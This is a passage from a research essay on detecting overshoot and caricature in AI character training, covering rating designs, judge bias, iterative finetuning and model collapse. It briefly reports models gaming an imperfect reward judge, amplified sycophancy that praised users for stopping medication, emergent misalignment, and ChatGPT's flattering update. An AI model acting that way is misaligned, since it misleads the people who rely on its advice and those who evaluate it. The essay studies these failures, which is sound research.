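| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's predictions about itself | 0.24 |

A developer could first train a small model on the humorous data and see what else changes. This won't catch everything, because results can differ between models. For example, the same data made the sarcastic persona much more prone to emergent misalignment on Llama but not on Qwen. Prompting takes even less compute, but a prompt-based forecast would have missed the link between sarcasm and misalignment in the preprint's matrix, because that link appeared only after training. Both methods are still useful for deciding what to measure first.

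### When a collateral shift is evidence of overshoot

Suppose the developer finds that the humorous assistant's sarcasm has risen from 10 to 20. The two traits may be entangled, so that some sarcasm comes with humour at any strength. In that case, the rise would not show that humour training went too far. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026) found this kind of entanglement when steering the Big Five traits in two models. Steering one trait changed others even after the researchers had made the steering directions mathematically independent.

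To find out, the developer has to measure sarcasm at several levels of humour, for instance by scaling the humour adapter up and down. Two assistants might give these results.

| Humour | 30 | 45 | 60 (target) | 75 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, assistant D | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Sarcasm, assistant E | 10 | 11 | 12 | 25 | 45 |

Reaching the humour target, without overshooting it, brings D's sarcasm to 20. If that is too much, the developer must either accept less humour or find training examples that separate the two traits. E's sarcasm is also 20, but because its humour has gone well past the target of 60. Reducing humour to 60 would bring sarcasm down to 12, undoing most of its rise from 10.

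Hunter and colleagues' results can't show which pattern is more common. Their runs with larger intended effects tended to have larger collateral effects, but that correlation (0.45) is across different traits and methods, not across increasing strengths of one trait. Without a curve like the ones above, a collateral shift is a reason to measure the target trait again.

A lack of change in other traits also doesn't rule out runaway exaggeration. An assistant could joke in every sentence, scoring 90 on the humour scale, and still be as candid, kind and careful as the original model. Its column in the matrix would look perfect, with a large number on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

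## Judgments by people and by models that a character has become a caricature

An assistant can be tiresome because it expresses a trait in the same few ways, even when the trait is at its target strength, its other traits are unchanged and it stays serious when it should. Suppose a user has just failed a third driving test. One assistant replies, "Oh no, after a whole month of practising that roundabout! I'm so sorry. Was it the roundabout again, or something new?" Another replies, "I hear you. Driving tests can be hard. Be kind to yourself." When the same user asks about a tax form, the second assistant replies, "I hear you. Tax forms can be hard. Be kind to yourself."

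On a warmth scale, the first assistant might score 85 and the second 35. If the developer wanted 35, the first is warmer than intended, but its warmth responds to what the user said. The second has the intended score but is already a caricature, because its warmth doesn't respond in this way.

### Individuation and exaggeration

The early work on measuring caricature in language models studied simulated people rather than assistants. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers as 15 personas, most of them defined by race, gender, age or politics. When they asked for a comment on computers and electronics, GPT-4 wrote about computers if the persona was "a person" but about identity if it was a nonbinary person.

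Under their definition, which builds on one by Perkins from 1975, a caricature individuates its subject, or makes it easy to tell from others, by exaggerating the features that set it apart. Individuation alone is not a fault, since training an assistant to be humorous has failed if nobody can tell it from a plain one.

To measure individuation, Cheng and colleagues train a classifier to separate a persona's texts from texts on the same topic with no persona. An accuracy of 50% means that it can't tell them apart. To measure exaggeration, they ask whether a text is closer to the persona or to the topic. For the humorous assistant, the method would need two reference sets: the original model's plain replies about basil, and the humorous assistant's replies when nobody has given it a topic. The developer finds the words that are distinctly more common in each set and averages their embeddings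 (lists of numbers that represent meaning in context). Subtracting the topic average from the persona average gives an axis. The exaggeration score is then

$$E = \frac{c - c_{\text{plain}}}{c_{\text{no topic}} - c_{\text{plain}}}$$

where c is the average cosine similarity between the axis and the replies under test, and the other two terms are the same average for the reference sets. A score of 0 means that the replies resemble plain gardening advice, and 1 means that they resemble what the assistant writes when it has nothing to talk about except itself.

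Suppose the plain replies average −0.10 and the no-topic replies, which are mostly quips about being a computer program, average 0.40. An assistant that jokes about dead basil might average 0.10 and get an exaggeration score of 0.4. One that puts a computer quip into its watering advice might average 0.35 and score 0.9, even if it jokes less often.

In the GPT-4 experiments, the classifier identified every persona at better than chance. In the interviews, its accuracy was above 95% for all of them, so the personas could be ranked only by their exaggeration scores, not by individuation. General topics such as "health" produced more caricature than specific ones, and the nonbinary, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas were among the most exaggerated in both settings. If assistants behave similarly, a developer who tests only precise questions about basil will see less caricature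 than one who also includes "tell me about plants".

A character can score low on exaggeration and still be flawed. GPT-4's simulated women scored low, yet their comments contained plenty of gender stereotypes. The measure might well also miss an assistant that made the same pun about "putting down roots" in every gardening reply, because the pun is close to the topic. Cheng and colleagues treat the measure as a test for one kind of failure, to be used alongside others, and they applied it only to single responses.

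The classifier that Maiya and colleagues used in their break-character tests also measures something like individuation, since it identifies which of eleven personas wrote a reply. Stock phrases would make the personas easier to identify, so the classifier's high F1 scores are compatible with either well-developed or crude characters.

### From a list of traits to a caricature

Later researchers have mostly used the idea in further work on simulation. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for building simulations with many language model agents, includes CoMPosT's two scores as a benchmark task. The task tests the framework more than the scores themselves, because it checks whether the framework can reproduce the original distribution of scores.

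In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) offer a possible explanation for exaggeration. They turned answers to a US election survey into personas and let agents with these personas post, repost and follow one another on a simulated Twitter. With full personas, the network split almost completely along party lines. When the researchers removed the statements about whom each agent loved or hated, which party it belonged to and how it had voted, cross-party ties rose towards the levels in real Twitter networks, although the agents still had a stated ideology.

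The suggested explanation is that a survey records people's positions but not their salience, meaning how much people care about them, so the model treats an answer written into a persona as an instruction that always applies. Adding non-political interests to the personas didn't reduce the polarization.

The same thing could happen in character training. The teacher in Open Character Training considers its traits before every reply, so it may use playful analogies even in a reply about tax, and the student then learns to do the same. If the result for political personas carries over, which is very uncertain, balancing the constitution with extra traits might not help. The developer could easily check this by deleting one statement at a time from the teacher's prompt and seeing which deletion lowers the exaggeration score of its answers.

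### The coherence comparison

Maiya and colleagues say their trained characters avoid the over-exaggerated responses that other methods produce. Their main quantitative evidence is a comparison of coherence. For each of 500 prompts, GLM 4.5 Air picked the more coherent of two replies in the same persona. These are the shares of comparisons the fully trained model won, averaged over all personas.

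| Trained model compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Activation steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Distillation only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The 56.5% for Gemma has a standard error of 6.2 points, so it is indistinguishable from chance (50%). The other results are far from chance. The researchers had the impression that Gemma, when prompted, expressed traits with less exaggeration than the other two models.

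However, the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, was also the teacher, and a judge may favour text that resembles its own. This could inflate the trained model's results against prompting and steering, whose replies were produced without GLM. The objection is weaker for the last row, because the distilled models had also learned from GLM and still lost. Maiya and colleagues also kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the replies. That removes a bias towards whichever reply comes first, but it also discards many close calls. If the judge were consistent on 200 of 500 pairs and the trained model won 160 of those, the table would show 80%, although the judge had no stable preference on the other 300.

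A fair comparison of steering and training would also first match the two methods on intensity. The researchers tuned steering by hand, with constants of 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma, and found its intensity hard to control. In their published example, a user suggests that vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money. The steered sarcastic model answers in capitals and then in a long hyphenated chain of words, while the trained model mocks the user's research on YouTube. The steered reply is plainly worse, but it is also much more intense, and Jin and colleagues found that coherence tends to fall when steering is strong.

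Even a perfect coherence judge would not measure whether a character is realistic, since a reply with nine basil puns in a row can still be coherent. As evidence of realism, Maiya and colleagues offer selected examples, which they call anecdotal. In one pair of replies, the user has had enough of her husband. A version of GPT-4o from an earlier study, made malicious by training on insecure code, suggests a hitman. The Llama model trained to be malicious asks which parts of the marriage feel suffocating. The second reply is more believable as manipulation, but the models differ in size and training, and the examples were hand-picked. The researchers say that human raters and other judge models would strengthen their findings.

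### What people's ratings measure

People who rate a chatbot's personality in studies usually answer questions about something other than caricature, and a caricature can score well on many of those questions.

*The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) tested whether people could recognize a chatbot's intended personality. In the study, 193 people each chatted for three minutes with one of eight versions of a fundraising chatbot and were then asked to identify its personality. An answer of "I am not sure" counted as wrong. Participants perceived most versions as intended, though some traits interfered with each other when combined. This is a sensible way to check that a personality comes across, but it doesn't show whether the personality is exaggerated, since an assistant that opened every message with "I hear you" would pass easily.

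Consistency has the same weakness, because an assistant that relies on three stock phrases is highly consistent. In *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026), 20 people rated simulated patients on five-point scales. Average consistency was between 4.4 and 4.8 in every condition, while adaptivity ratings varied much more, dropping to 2.7 for one version of a guarded patient.

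People may even prefer the more stereotyped version. *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) compared personas written by people with personas generated by a language model. Participants rated the generated personas as more stereotypical but also more relatable, consistent and clear. Cheng and colleagues had already warned that believability is a risky test for simulations of groups people rarely meet, because people more readily believe stereotypes about those groups. The risk seems smaller for an assistant's sense of humour, since everyone has met both funny people and people who try to be funny and fail.

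In *Vibe Check* (2025), people used assistants with low, medium or high personality expression for practical tasks. They liked the medium version most, rating it 4.8 for likeability, against 4.0 for low and 4.3 for high. They also rated the medium version as more intelligent than the high one, but that difference was not significant after allowing for multiple comparisons (p = 0.039, against a threshold of 0.017). The paper describes the overall pattern as an inverted U. The likeability result supports that description and is a reason not to assume that more character is better. But it doesn't show whether people disliked the amount of personality or the crude way in which the model expressed it. Approval can also be misleading, as it was when users in early tests liked the flattering GPT-4o update.

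### Where model judges part from people

Model judges are much cheaper than people, but they can judge character differently. In *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (2026), three people checked replies by simulated clients. Each found at least 88% of the replies coherent, while GPT-4 found only about 70% coherent. This strictness matters mainly when the developer sets an absolute limit.

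*JudgeProfile* (2026) includes a case that is closer to the problem of caricature. A user greets the chatbot as Obi-Wan Kenobi. In one reply the chatbot explains that it is an AI, and in the other it plays the Jedi master. Of 21 model judges, 12 preferred the plain reply. Of seven people, six preferred the role-play and one chose neither. Yet all the people, and every model that took a position, found the role-play more interesting and more creative. This is only one case from a collection of contested ones, but it suggests asking model judges about specific features and leaving the overall verdict to people.

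According to *PersonaEval* (2025), researchers have seldom tested whether models can judge role-play as people do. Before using a model to detect caricature, a developer should check whether it agrees with human raters on the assistant's own replies.

### Self-descriptions

Maiya and colleagues avoided self-reports because earlier work had found them only weakly correlated with how people perceive an assistant's personality. Asking an assistant whether it jokes too much may therefore be a poor substitute for asking raters.

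Models' self-reports also predict their behaviour poorly. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models personality questionnaires and then tasks that measured risk-taking, bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the associations between a reported trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. Only one model, the largest Qwen, did clearly better than chance, at 82%.

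They also prompted the models to be agreeable, and self-reported agreeableness rose sharply (coefficient 3.95). To measure sycophancy, they asked a model about a moral dilemma, asked again with a user's contrary opinion attached, and checked whether its answer switched. The prompt had almost no effect on sycophancy (0.03, p = 0.67). A developer of a warm assistant might be delighted, since the aim is usually warmth without caving in, but they could not have predicted this behavior from the questionnaire score.

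Self-reports are probably even less informative after Open Character Training, because the introspection stage trains the model on thousands of its own self-descriptions. If the model calls its humour "gentle and varied", it may just be repeating its training data.

### A blinded rating design

To get direct judgments of caricature, the developer can show each rater ten replies from one assistant to different users, along with the users' messages. The raters answer separate questions without knowing which assistant wrote the replies or what result the developer hopes for.

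| Quality | Question | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | How humorous are these replies? | 0–100, with sample replies |
| Believability | Could one person with a real sense of humour have written all ten? | 1–7 |
| Fit | Does the humour suit what each user wrote? | 1–7 |

Here are hypothetical averages for three assistants with a humour target of 60.

| Assistant | Intensity | Believability | Fit |
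|---|---|---|---|
| F | 61 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| G | 84 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| H | 38 | 2.4 | 4.3 |

G is too funny for many of its users, but raters find it believable as a character, so reducing its humor may be enough. H is a caricature even though its humor is already low. Reducing the humor further would only make the stock jokes rarer, and raising it to 60 would make them unbearable, so H needs more varied training data.

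*PsyAgent* (2026) had raters score trait fidelity, appropriateness to the context, consistency and naturalness on separate seven-point scales. The raters then chose which transcript better matched the persona, without knowing which system had produced each one. That comparison is best left out when the aim is to detect caricature, because a caricature may match a short description better than a subtle character does. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) used one annotator per sample and a single score that combined character fidelity and dialogue quality. G and H could get the same combined score for opposite reasons, and nobody could calculate how well raters agree when each sample has only one.

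Raters may not judge qualities independently even when asked about each one separately. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants rated models on three sliders, for preference, engagingness and how well the model seemed to know their tastes, and all three ratings were positively correlated. The qualities may be partly related, but a rater who enjoys a reply may also rate it higher on everything else. Giving each question to a different group of raters prevents this but requires more raters.

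The developer should also include unlabelled sets of replies by human writers, some at the target trait strength and some deliberately caricatured at low, medium and high intensity. Like Kaplan's known doses, these show whether the method can detect caricature. If raters give the deliberate caricatures a 5 for believability, a 5 for the assistant is only weak evidence that its character is believable.

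### When raters disagree

An average believability of 4 could come from twenty people who all chose 4, or from ten who chose 6 and ten who chose 2. In the second case, half the raters find the assistant believable and half don't. Adding raters would make the average more precise but wouldn't remove this disagreement. The developer has to decide beforehand how many users can find the assistant unbelievable, for example by requiring that no more than one rater in ten scores believability below 3.

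Other disagreement is noise. Showing raters the same set twice, some distance apart, helps identify it, because someone who gives the set a 2 and later a 6 is not expressing a settled taste. Averaging across raters reduces this noise well. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses an online quiz in which 3.4 million people rated fictional characters, typically on about 20 items each. Each person contributes little, and the reliability comes from the number of raters per item.

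A common summary of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the average squared difference between ratings of the same set, and D_e is the average squared difference between ratings drawn at random from all sets. If D_o is 1 and D_e is 4, alpha is 0.75, which is fairly good. If the developer tests only assistants of similar quality, so that D_e is 1.1, alpha falls to 0.09 even though the raters are as close to each other as before. A low alpha can mean that the raters disagree or that the assistants differ little. Including the deliberate caricatures widens the range of ratings and makes alpha easier to interpret.

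### Tics that appear only with repetition

The design uses ten replies because a rater can't notice repetition in a single reply. Suppose the assistant makes a quip about being a computer program in 40% of its replies, independently each time. A rater who reads three replies has a 35% chance of seeing the quip at least twice, while a rater who reads ten has a 95% chance.

The sarcastic Llama model may have a habit of remarking that it is an AI. In its reply about vaccines, it says it has no surprised face because it is "just a language model". Asked what it likes to talk about with people, it describes itself as "just code running on servers somewhere". Such a remark is a natural response only to the second question. Maiya and colleagues regard the increase in such remarks after introspection as a greater ability to express character. Each remark is fine by itself, and two samples aren't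 enough to tell how often the model makes them.

People may judge a character differently after a month of daily use than after reading ten replies in one sitting, because a joke they first welcomed may become annoying. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports one study of a single exposure, with 1,506 people, and another of repeated exposure, for which 2,028 signed up. Before these studies, the strength of relationship-seeking behaviour was calibrated with 297 people, who rated the trait, coherence and their own preference separately. A developer could run a smaller test by having fifty people use the assistant for two weeks and rate it on the first and last days. If their believability ratings fall from, say, 5.8 to 3.5 while blinded raters see no change in the replies themselves, repetition is the likely cause. Participants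 can usually name the phrase that annoys them, and the developer can then search the replies to see how often it occurs.

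## Measurements over successive checkpoints and training rounds

A single score can't show whether a trait is levelling off or running away, but the gains from one round to the next can.

### The ratio between gains

A trait saturates when its successive gains shrink towards zero, so that its intensity approaches a limit. It compounds when the gains stay the same size or grow. Let s be the starting score, d the gain in the first round and r the ratio of each gain to the one before. If r stays constant, the gains are d, dr, dr² and so on, and unless r is exactly 1, the score after n rounds is

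$$x_n = s + d\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

When r is below 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the score approaches

$$x_\infty = s + \frac{d}{1-r}$$

When r is 1, each round adds the same amount, d, and when r is above 1, each round adds more than the last. In both cases the score keeps rising until something else stops it, such as the top of the scale or replies that no longer make sense.

Here are three hypothetical assistants that start at 30 and have a target of 60.

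| First gain | r | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.6 | 42 | 49 | 54 | 56 | 58 | 59 | 60 |
| 12 | 0.8 | 42 | 52 | 59 | 65 | 70 | 74 | 90 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 36 | 44 | 53 | 65 | 79 | 98 | none |

The compounding assistant has the lowest score for the first three rounds. A developer who looked only at the size of the first gain would worry about the other two assistants.

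The assistant with r = 0.8 saturates at 90, which is 30 points above the target, so saturation alone doesn't show that training succeeded. After three rounds it scores 59, and the result is fine if the developer stops there. If the developer keeps going, for example by retraining the assistant every month on recent conversations, the score will pass the target and approach 90, even though each gain is smaller than the last.

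Gains can also shrink because scores are nearing the top of the scale. Scores of 80, 90 and 95 have raw gains of 10 and 5, so r appears to be 0.5 and the formula gives a limit of 80 + 10/0.5 = 100, the maximum score. On the logit scale, which stretches out the ends, the gains are about 0.81 and 0.75, so growth has hardly slowed. A developer should therefore be suspicious of a projected limit close to 100. The gains of the assistant with r = 0.6 shrink on the logit scale too (0.52, 0.29, 0.17), and its scores are far from the top.

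*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) applies a similar transform, the probit, to the rates at which fine-tuned models show a persona. On that scale, rates outside the training topics often fall on a straight line when plotted against rates inside them.

### Checkpoints within one round

A developer can also save checkpoints during a single round and score each one. *Side Effects of Character Training* used EigenBench to score Qwen 2.5 7B at several points in DPO and introspection as it learned the loving persona. Much of the gain in lovingness had appeared partway through DPO, and some intermediate checkpoints scored higher than the final DPO checkpoint. The score peaked at the end of introspection.

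The trait seems to nearly saturate, then start rising again when the training data changes. During DPO, the student learns from a fixed set of pairs, so its gains would probably shrink regardless of what happened in later rounds. Introspection uses new data that the student has written itself, but the recipe does this only once, so we can't tell whether the gain from another round would be larger or smaller.

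As in the preprint's matrix, the error bars don't cover differences between training runs, and the scores are relative to the other models in the comparison. The scores can rank the checkpoints by lovingness, but they can't show whether the most loving one was too loving.

The other traits also changed throughout training. Goodness fell during DPO as lovingness rose, and the side effects on the remaining traits differed between checkpoints. A developer who returns to an earlier checkpoint because the final one is too loving may therefore get different side effects, not just weaker ones. According to the preprint's appendix, its matrix of side effects covers models from the end of DPO, so it leaves out any that introspection adds.

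Longer training doesn't always shift a model's personality much. *Objective Matters* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on varying amounts of school maths problems and measured the "Dark Triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). At small and medium amounts, most changes were too small to distinguish from noise. With a penalty for diverging from the original model, there was almost no measurable change at any amount. But such a penalty might work less well over many rounds, because its effect depends on which model is treated as the original.

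### Retraining a model on its own answers

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, come closest to testing character over many rounds. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They gave Qwen and Llama models one of seven traits, including "bliss" (a mystical, effusive manner), "lucky" (superstitious optimism), sycophancy and hopelessness. They then trained each new model on the previous model's answers to everyday questions about work, health and relationships.

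For each trait, GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 test questions on a scale from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model.

| Training | Each round starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on chat answers | The initial model | Usually steady or fading |
| Supervised, on documents | The initial model | Amplified in 12 of 270 runs |
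| DPO | The previous round's model | Often amplified, sometimes to an extreme |
| DPO | The initial model | Mostly steady |

In the supervised runs, the results depended heavily on the amount of data. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, bliss stayed roughly constant, and in some runs it lasted 20 rounds without growing. With 30 or 40 answers per round, the lucky trait grew if the first model had learned from 24 examples, but fell almost to zero by the sixth round if it had learned from 26.

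DPO behaved differently because Roe and colleagues used the latest model's answers as the preferred ones and the initial model's as the rejected ones. Each round therefore pushed the model towards its latest behaviour and away from its original behaviour. In these runs, bliss grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment hardly at all. The lucky trait grew in every run that used at least 80 pairs per round. Scores stayed close to the initial model's at first, then climbed, and in some runs levelled off at an extreme. In the recurrence above, r would start above 1 and later fall below it. A developer who measured only the first round or two could easily have missed the growth.

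The moving reference model probably contributes to this. DPO penalizes a model for moving away from a reference copy, and in these experiments the reference was the model that the round started from. Suppose the penalty lets humour rise by at most 12 points per round. An assistant that restarts each round from a humour score of 30 can never pass 42. One that continues from its previous weights gets a new reference each round, so it can reach 42, then 54, then 66, and so on.

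Continuing from the previous weights doesn't seem to be enough by itself to amplify a trait. Roe and colleagues found no significant amplification when they continued supervised training on documents this way. For the hopelessness trait, supervised training on chat answers gave much the same mixture of growth and decay whether they continued or restarted. Traits grew reliably only when the researchers combined continued weights with a preference for the latest model's answers.

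This gives some reason to expect that repeating introspection, which is supervised, would leave humour steady or let it fade. But the evidence is weak, because introspection uses 12,000 transcripts, many of them long self-conversations, while most of these experiments used far fewer and much shorter examples. Repeating the distillation stage with the same GLM answers would also differ from the DPO experiments, because the preferred answers wouldn't become more humorous each time. Replacing GLM's answers with the student's own latest ones would be much closer to the setup that produced runaway growth.

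The DPO experiment also assumes that the latest answers always win. Real users may like a warmer assistant for several rounds, then find it cloying and start choosing less warm answers. Roe and colleagues acknowledge that users may stop preferring a trait when it becomes extreme. Their experiment therefore shows what happens if nobody objects, which is more realistic for an automated judge that rewards every increase than for human raters.

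### How growth damages the replies

In the supervised runs, amplification generally came with a loss of coherence. One model with the trait "lucky" ended up repeating good-luck emojis, and the judge scored it near the maximum for the trait. A model with the trait "hopeless" kept saying it was sorry. Roe and colleagues see this incoherence as a natural limit on amplification, since few people would keep using an assistant like that.

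The limit was weaker in the DPO runs, where coherence scores often stayed fairly high, but in one example the average sentence length fell sharply by the fourth round. A blissful model told a panicking user, "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." Each sentence makes sense, but a page of them is a caricature. A developer could catch this by tracking, alongside the trait score, sentence length and the share of replies containing each common phrase.

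Sycophancy may be harder to catch. Some supervised runs produced answers that praised users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils, often with the template "You're not just X, you're Y". These answers were fluent, so a coherence judge would probably not flag them.

### Gender bias over five rounds

Few studies publish a trait's score after every training round. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) do so for gender bias, which isn't a character trait but can grow in a similar way. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies, then on biographies it generated itself.

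They generated the new biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography. In few-shot generation, it wrote a new biography after reading three human examples. They also compared continuing training from the previous round's weights with restarting from the model trained on human text. Higher scores below mean a larger difference in how the model recognises men's and women's professions.

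| Weights and generation | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, seeded | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continued, few-shot | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Restarted, seeded | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Restarted, few-shot | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

Bias rose in the first round of all four series, but r was not constant in any of them. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that continued training amplifies bias more strongly and steadily than restarting does. The seeded results partly support this, though even there bias rose unevenly. In the few-shot results, the restarted model ended with much more bias than the continuously trained one.

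In the second row, the gender gap shrank from 18.8 in the second round to 13.5 in the fifth, but this isn't good news, because the model's MMLU score also dropped from 39% to 25%, which is what guessing would give on a test with four options per question. The gap may have shrunk only because the model was losing the ability to recognise professions at all. A falling trait score can likewise mean that an assistant is breaking down. If an assistant's humour score drops from 80 to 60 over two rounds, the developer should check that its replies still make sense before treating the drop as an improvement.

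The training statistics did not reveal the problem. In the continued, seeded series, perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6. But Proskurina and colleagues measured it on each round's own training data, and a model can easily predict its own writing. A developer who retrains a humorous assistant on its own jokes can expect perplexity to improve in the same way whether or not the jokes are getting worse.

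### Model collapse and the choice of data

Researchers had studied the effects of training models on generated text for several years before these experiments, usually under the name model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines this as a decline in performance as successive models train on more and more AI-generated data. The decline typically appears within a few generations of models if each generation gets too little new human data. The best-known early papers, by Shumailov and colleagues in 2023 and 2024, found that rare kinds of output disappear first.

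Sampling alone can narrow an assistant's humour to a few stock jokes over several rounds, even if its intensity stays at 60. Suppose a particular kind of dry joke appears in 1% of the assistant's replies. If the developer collects 100 replies for the next round, there is a 37% chance that none contains the joke, and the next model would then get no example of it. The most common puns would almost certainly still be in the data.

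Whether the developer replaces the old data or adds to it makes a large difference. If each model trains only on the previous model's output, the share of human data drops to zero immediately. If the developer keeps everything and adds the same amount of generated text each round, the human share falls to a fifth after four rounds and a tenth after nine. It still approaches zero, but *Position* (2025) argues that the model's error will likely stay bounded in this case. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) supports this for sufficiently well-behaved models but proves that others can collapse severely even when data accumulates.

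Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, tested data accumulation over twenty generations, each time adding generated posts and new human posts to a growing pool. On one set of tweets, quality and diversity hardly changed when a sixteenth of the added posts were generated. The losses grew as that share rose to an eighth and a quarter, then levelled off at about a half. The effects varied between datasets. Political bias could grow, shrink or reverse, depending on the political lean of the human data.

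Preventing collapse may not stop a trait from growing. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that accumulation reduced both collapse and the growth of political bias in GPT-2. In the version published in December 2025, Wang and colleagues reported instead that a right-leaning bias kept growing even when they mitigated collapse, and that the two problems involved different sets of neurons. The later conclusion deserves more weight, although GPT-2 is a small and very old model. A developer who adds old data to keep an assistant fluent should still measure whether its humour is growing.

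How a trait changes over successive rounds probably depends on the level of that trait in the data the developer adds. As a rough model, suppose that supervised training brings an assistant's humour to the average of its training data. An assistant at 80 that trains only on its own replies stays at 80. If half of the data consists of fixed replies that people have scored at 60, the assistant drops to 70 after the first round, then to 65 and 62.5 over the next two, approaching the target of 60. Adding human text with no humour instead of the fixed replies would pull the assistant below 60, and adding replies from its own earlier rounds would pull it towards its earlier levels.

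### When the training score keeps rising

In reward over-optimisation, a model learns to get higher scores from an imperfect judge while its answers get worse by the standard the judge was meant to represent. Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the classic demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, its scores from that model kept rising, but its scores from the large model eventually peaked and fell.

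For a humorous assistant, the imperfect judge might be a model that rewards any joke. The assistant's score from this judge could climb from 60 to 95 while human ratings of its believability rise from 4.5 to 5.8 and then drop to 3. The developer should score every checkpoint with at least one measure not used in training. If the two scores begin to diverge, the last checkpoint before the divergence is a good candidate to keep. A reward centred on 60 removes the incentive to go further, but only to the extent that the judge scores that level of humour accurately.

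### How many rounds and how many runs

Two rounds give one value of r, and measurement noise can make that value useless. The assistant with r = 0.6 in the hypothetical table scores 30, 42 and 49.2, which give the correct limit of 60. If the middle score is 2 points too high, the estimated limit is 52. If it is 2 points too low, r appears to be 0.92 and the estimated limit is 155. Errors of that size are quite likely with 30 test questions. Fitting a curve through many rounds is better than relying on any single ratio. Using the same questions each time also helps, because differences between questions then cancel out.

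Three or four rounds can also mislead for reasons other than noise. On a second measure of bias in Proskurina and colleagues' continued, seeded series, the first four gains were 0.14, 0.11, 0.07 and 0.07, which looks like saturation, but the fifth was 0.13. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found a reversal when they trained two 7-billion-parameter models on their own text over ten generations. They measured compositionality, roughly how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. It rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so extrapolating from the first three generations would have predicted the wrong direction.

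Guo and colleagues ran each condition five times with different random seeds, which determine the chance choices in training and sampling. Roe and colleagues' replications show why this is needed. They reran supervised setups in which a trait had amplified. The trait amplified again in 43 of 170 runs when they kept the first trained model and changed only the later random choices, but in only one of 170 when they also retrained the first model.

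For hopelessness, a likely reason is that a small difference in the initial training had a large effect. Going from 14 to 16 examples raised the first model from about 5% of the trait's scale to 40%. A retrained model often had too little of the trait to amplify. A repeated run should therefore start with a new distillation stage, not from a saved copy of the humorous assistant.

A reasonable minimum for a claim about a recipe might be six rounds in each of five complete runs. Six rounds give five successive ratios, enough to see whether r is steady, rising or falling. Five runs should reveal an effect that occurs in most runs, but may miss one that occurs only occasionally. Even if ten runs show no compounding, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that it occurs in no more than about one run in four. The developer also has to measure the assistant they release after every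 round, since it may behave differently from the recipe's other runs.

### A study that nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have repeated a character-training recipe over many rounds and compared the result with a stated target. Roe and colleagues come closest, but they chose their 12 questions per trait to give the model an opportunity to show that trait. They didn't test whether traits appeared where they were unwelcome, or define how much of any trait was enough.

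The missing study could start from the humorous constitution in Open Character Training, revised to state a target of 60 and include sample replies. The researchers would compare repeated introspection with repeated DPO on the assistant's own latest answers. They would also compare continuing from the previous weights with restarting, and replacing the data with adding to it. Five complete runs of each of the eight combinations, with six rounds per run, would require 240 rounds of training, which is a lot but feasible with small adapters on an 8-billion-parameter model. Each combination would also need a control without the humorous constitution.

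After each round, a fixed version of the judge would score humour on several hundred prompts, including sad conversations and requests to stop joking. Each time, the researchers would also recheck the judge against human ratings and measure untargeted traits, coherence and the frequency of stock phrases. Blinded raters could judge believability and fit at the start and after rounds three and six, using replies from every run. If the researchers saved every adapter, others could later test the same assistants for habits nobody had thought to measure.

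## Two cases from deployed chatbots

OpenAI has published accounts of two changes to ChatGPT's personality that went wrong. In one, training for a playful style also taught its models to keep mentioning goblins. In the other, an update to the default personality made the chatbot flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. Both cases show what overshoot looked like to a developer with hundreds of millions of users and which tests missed it, though neither was a controlled experiment.

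### Goblins and the Nerdy personality

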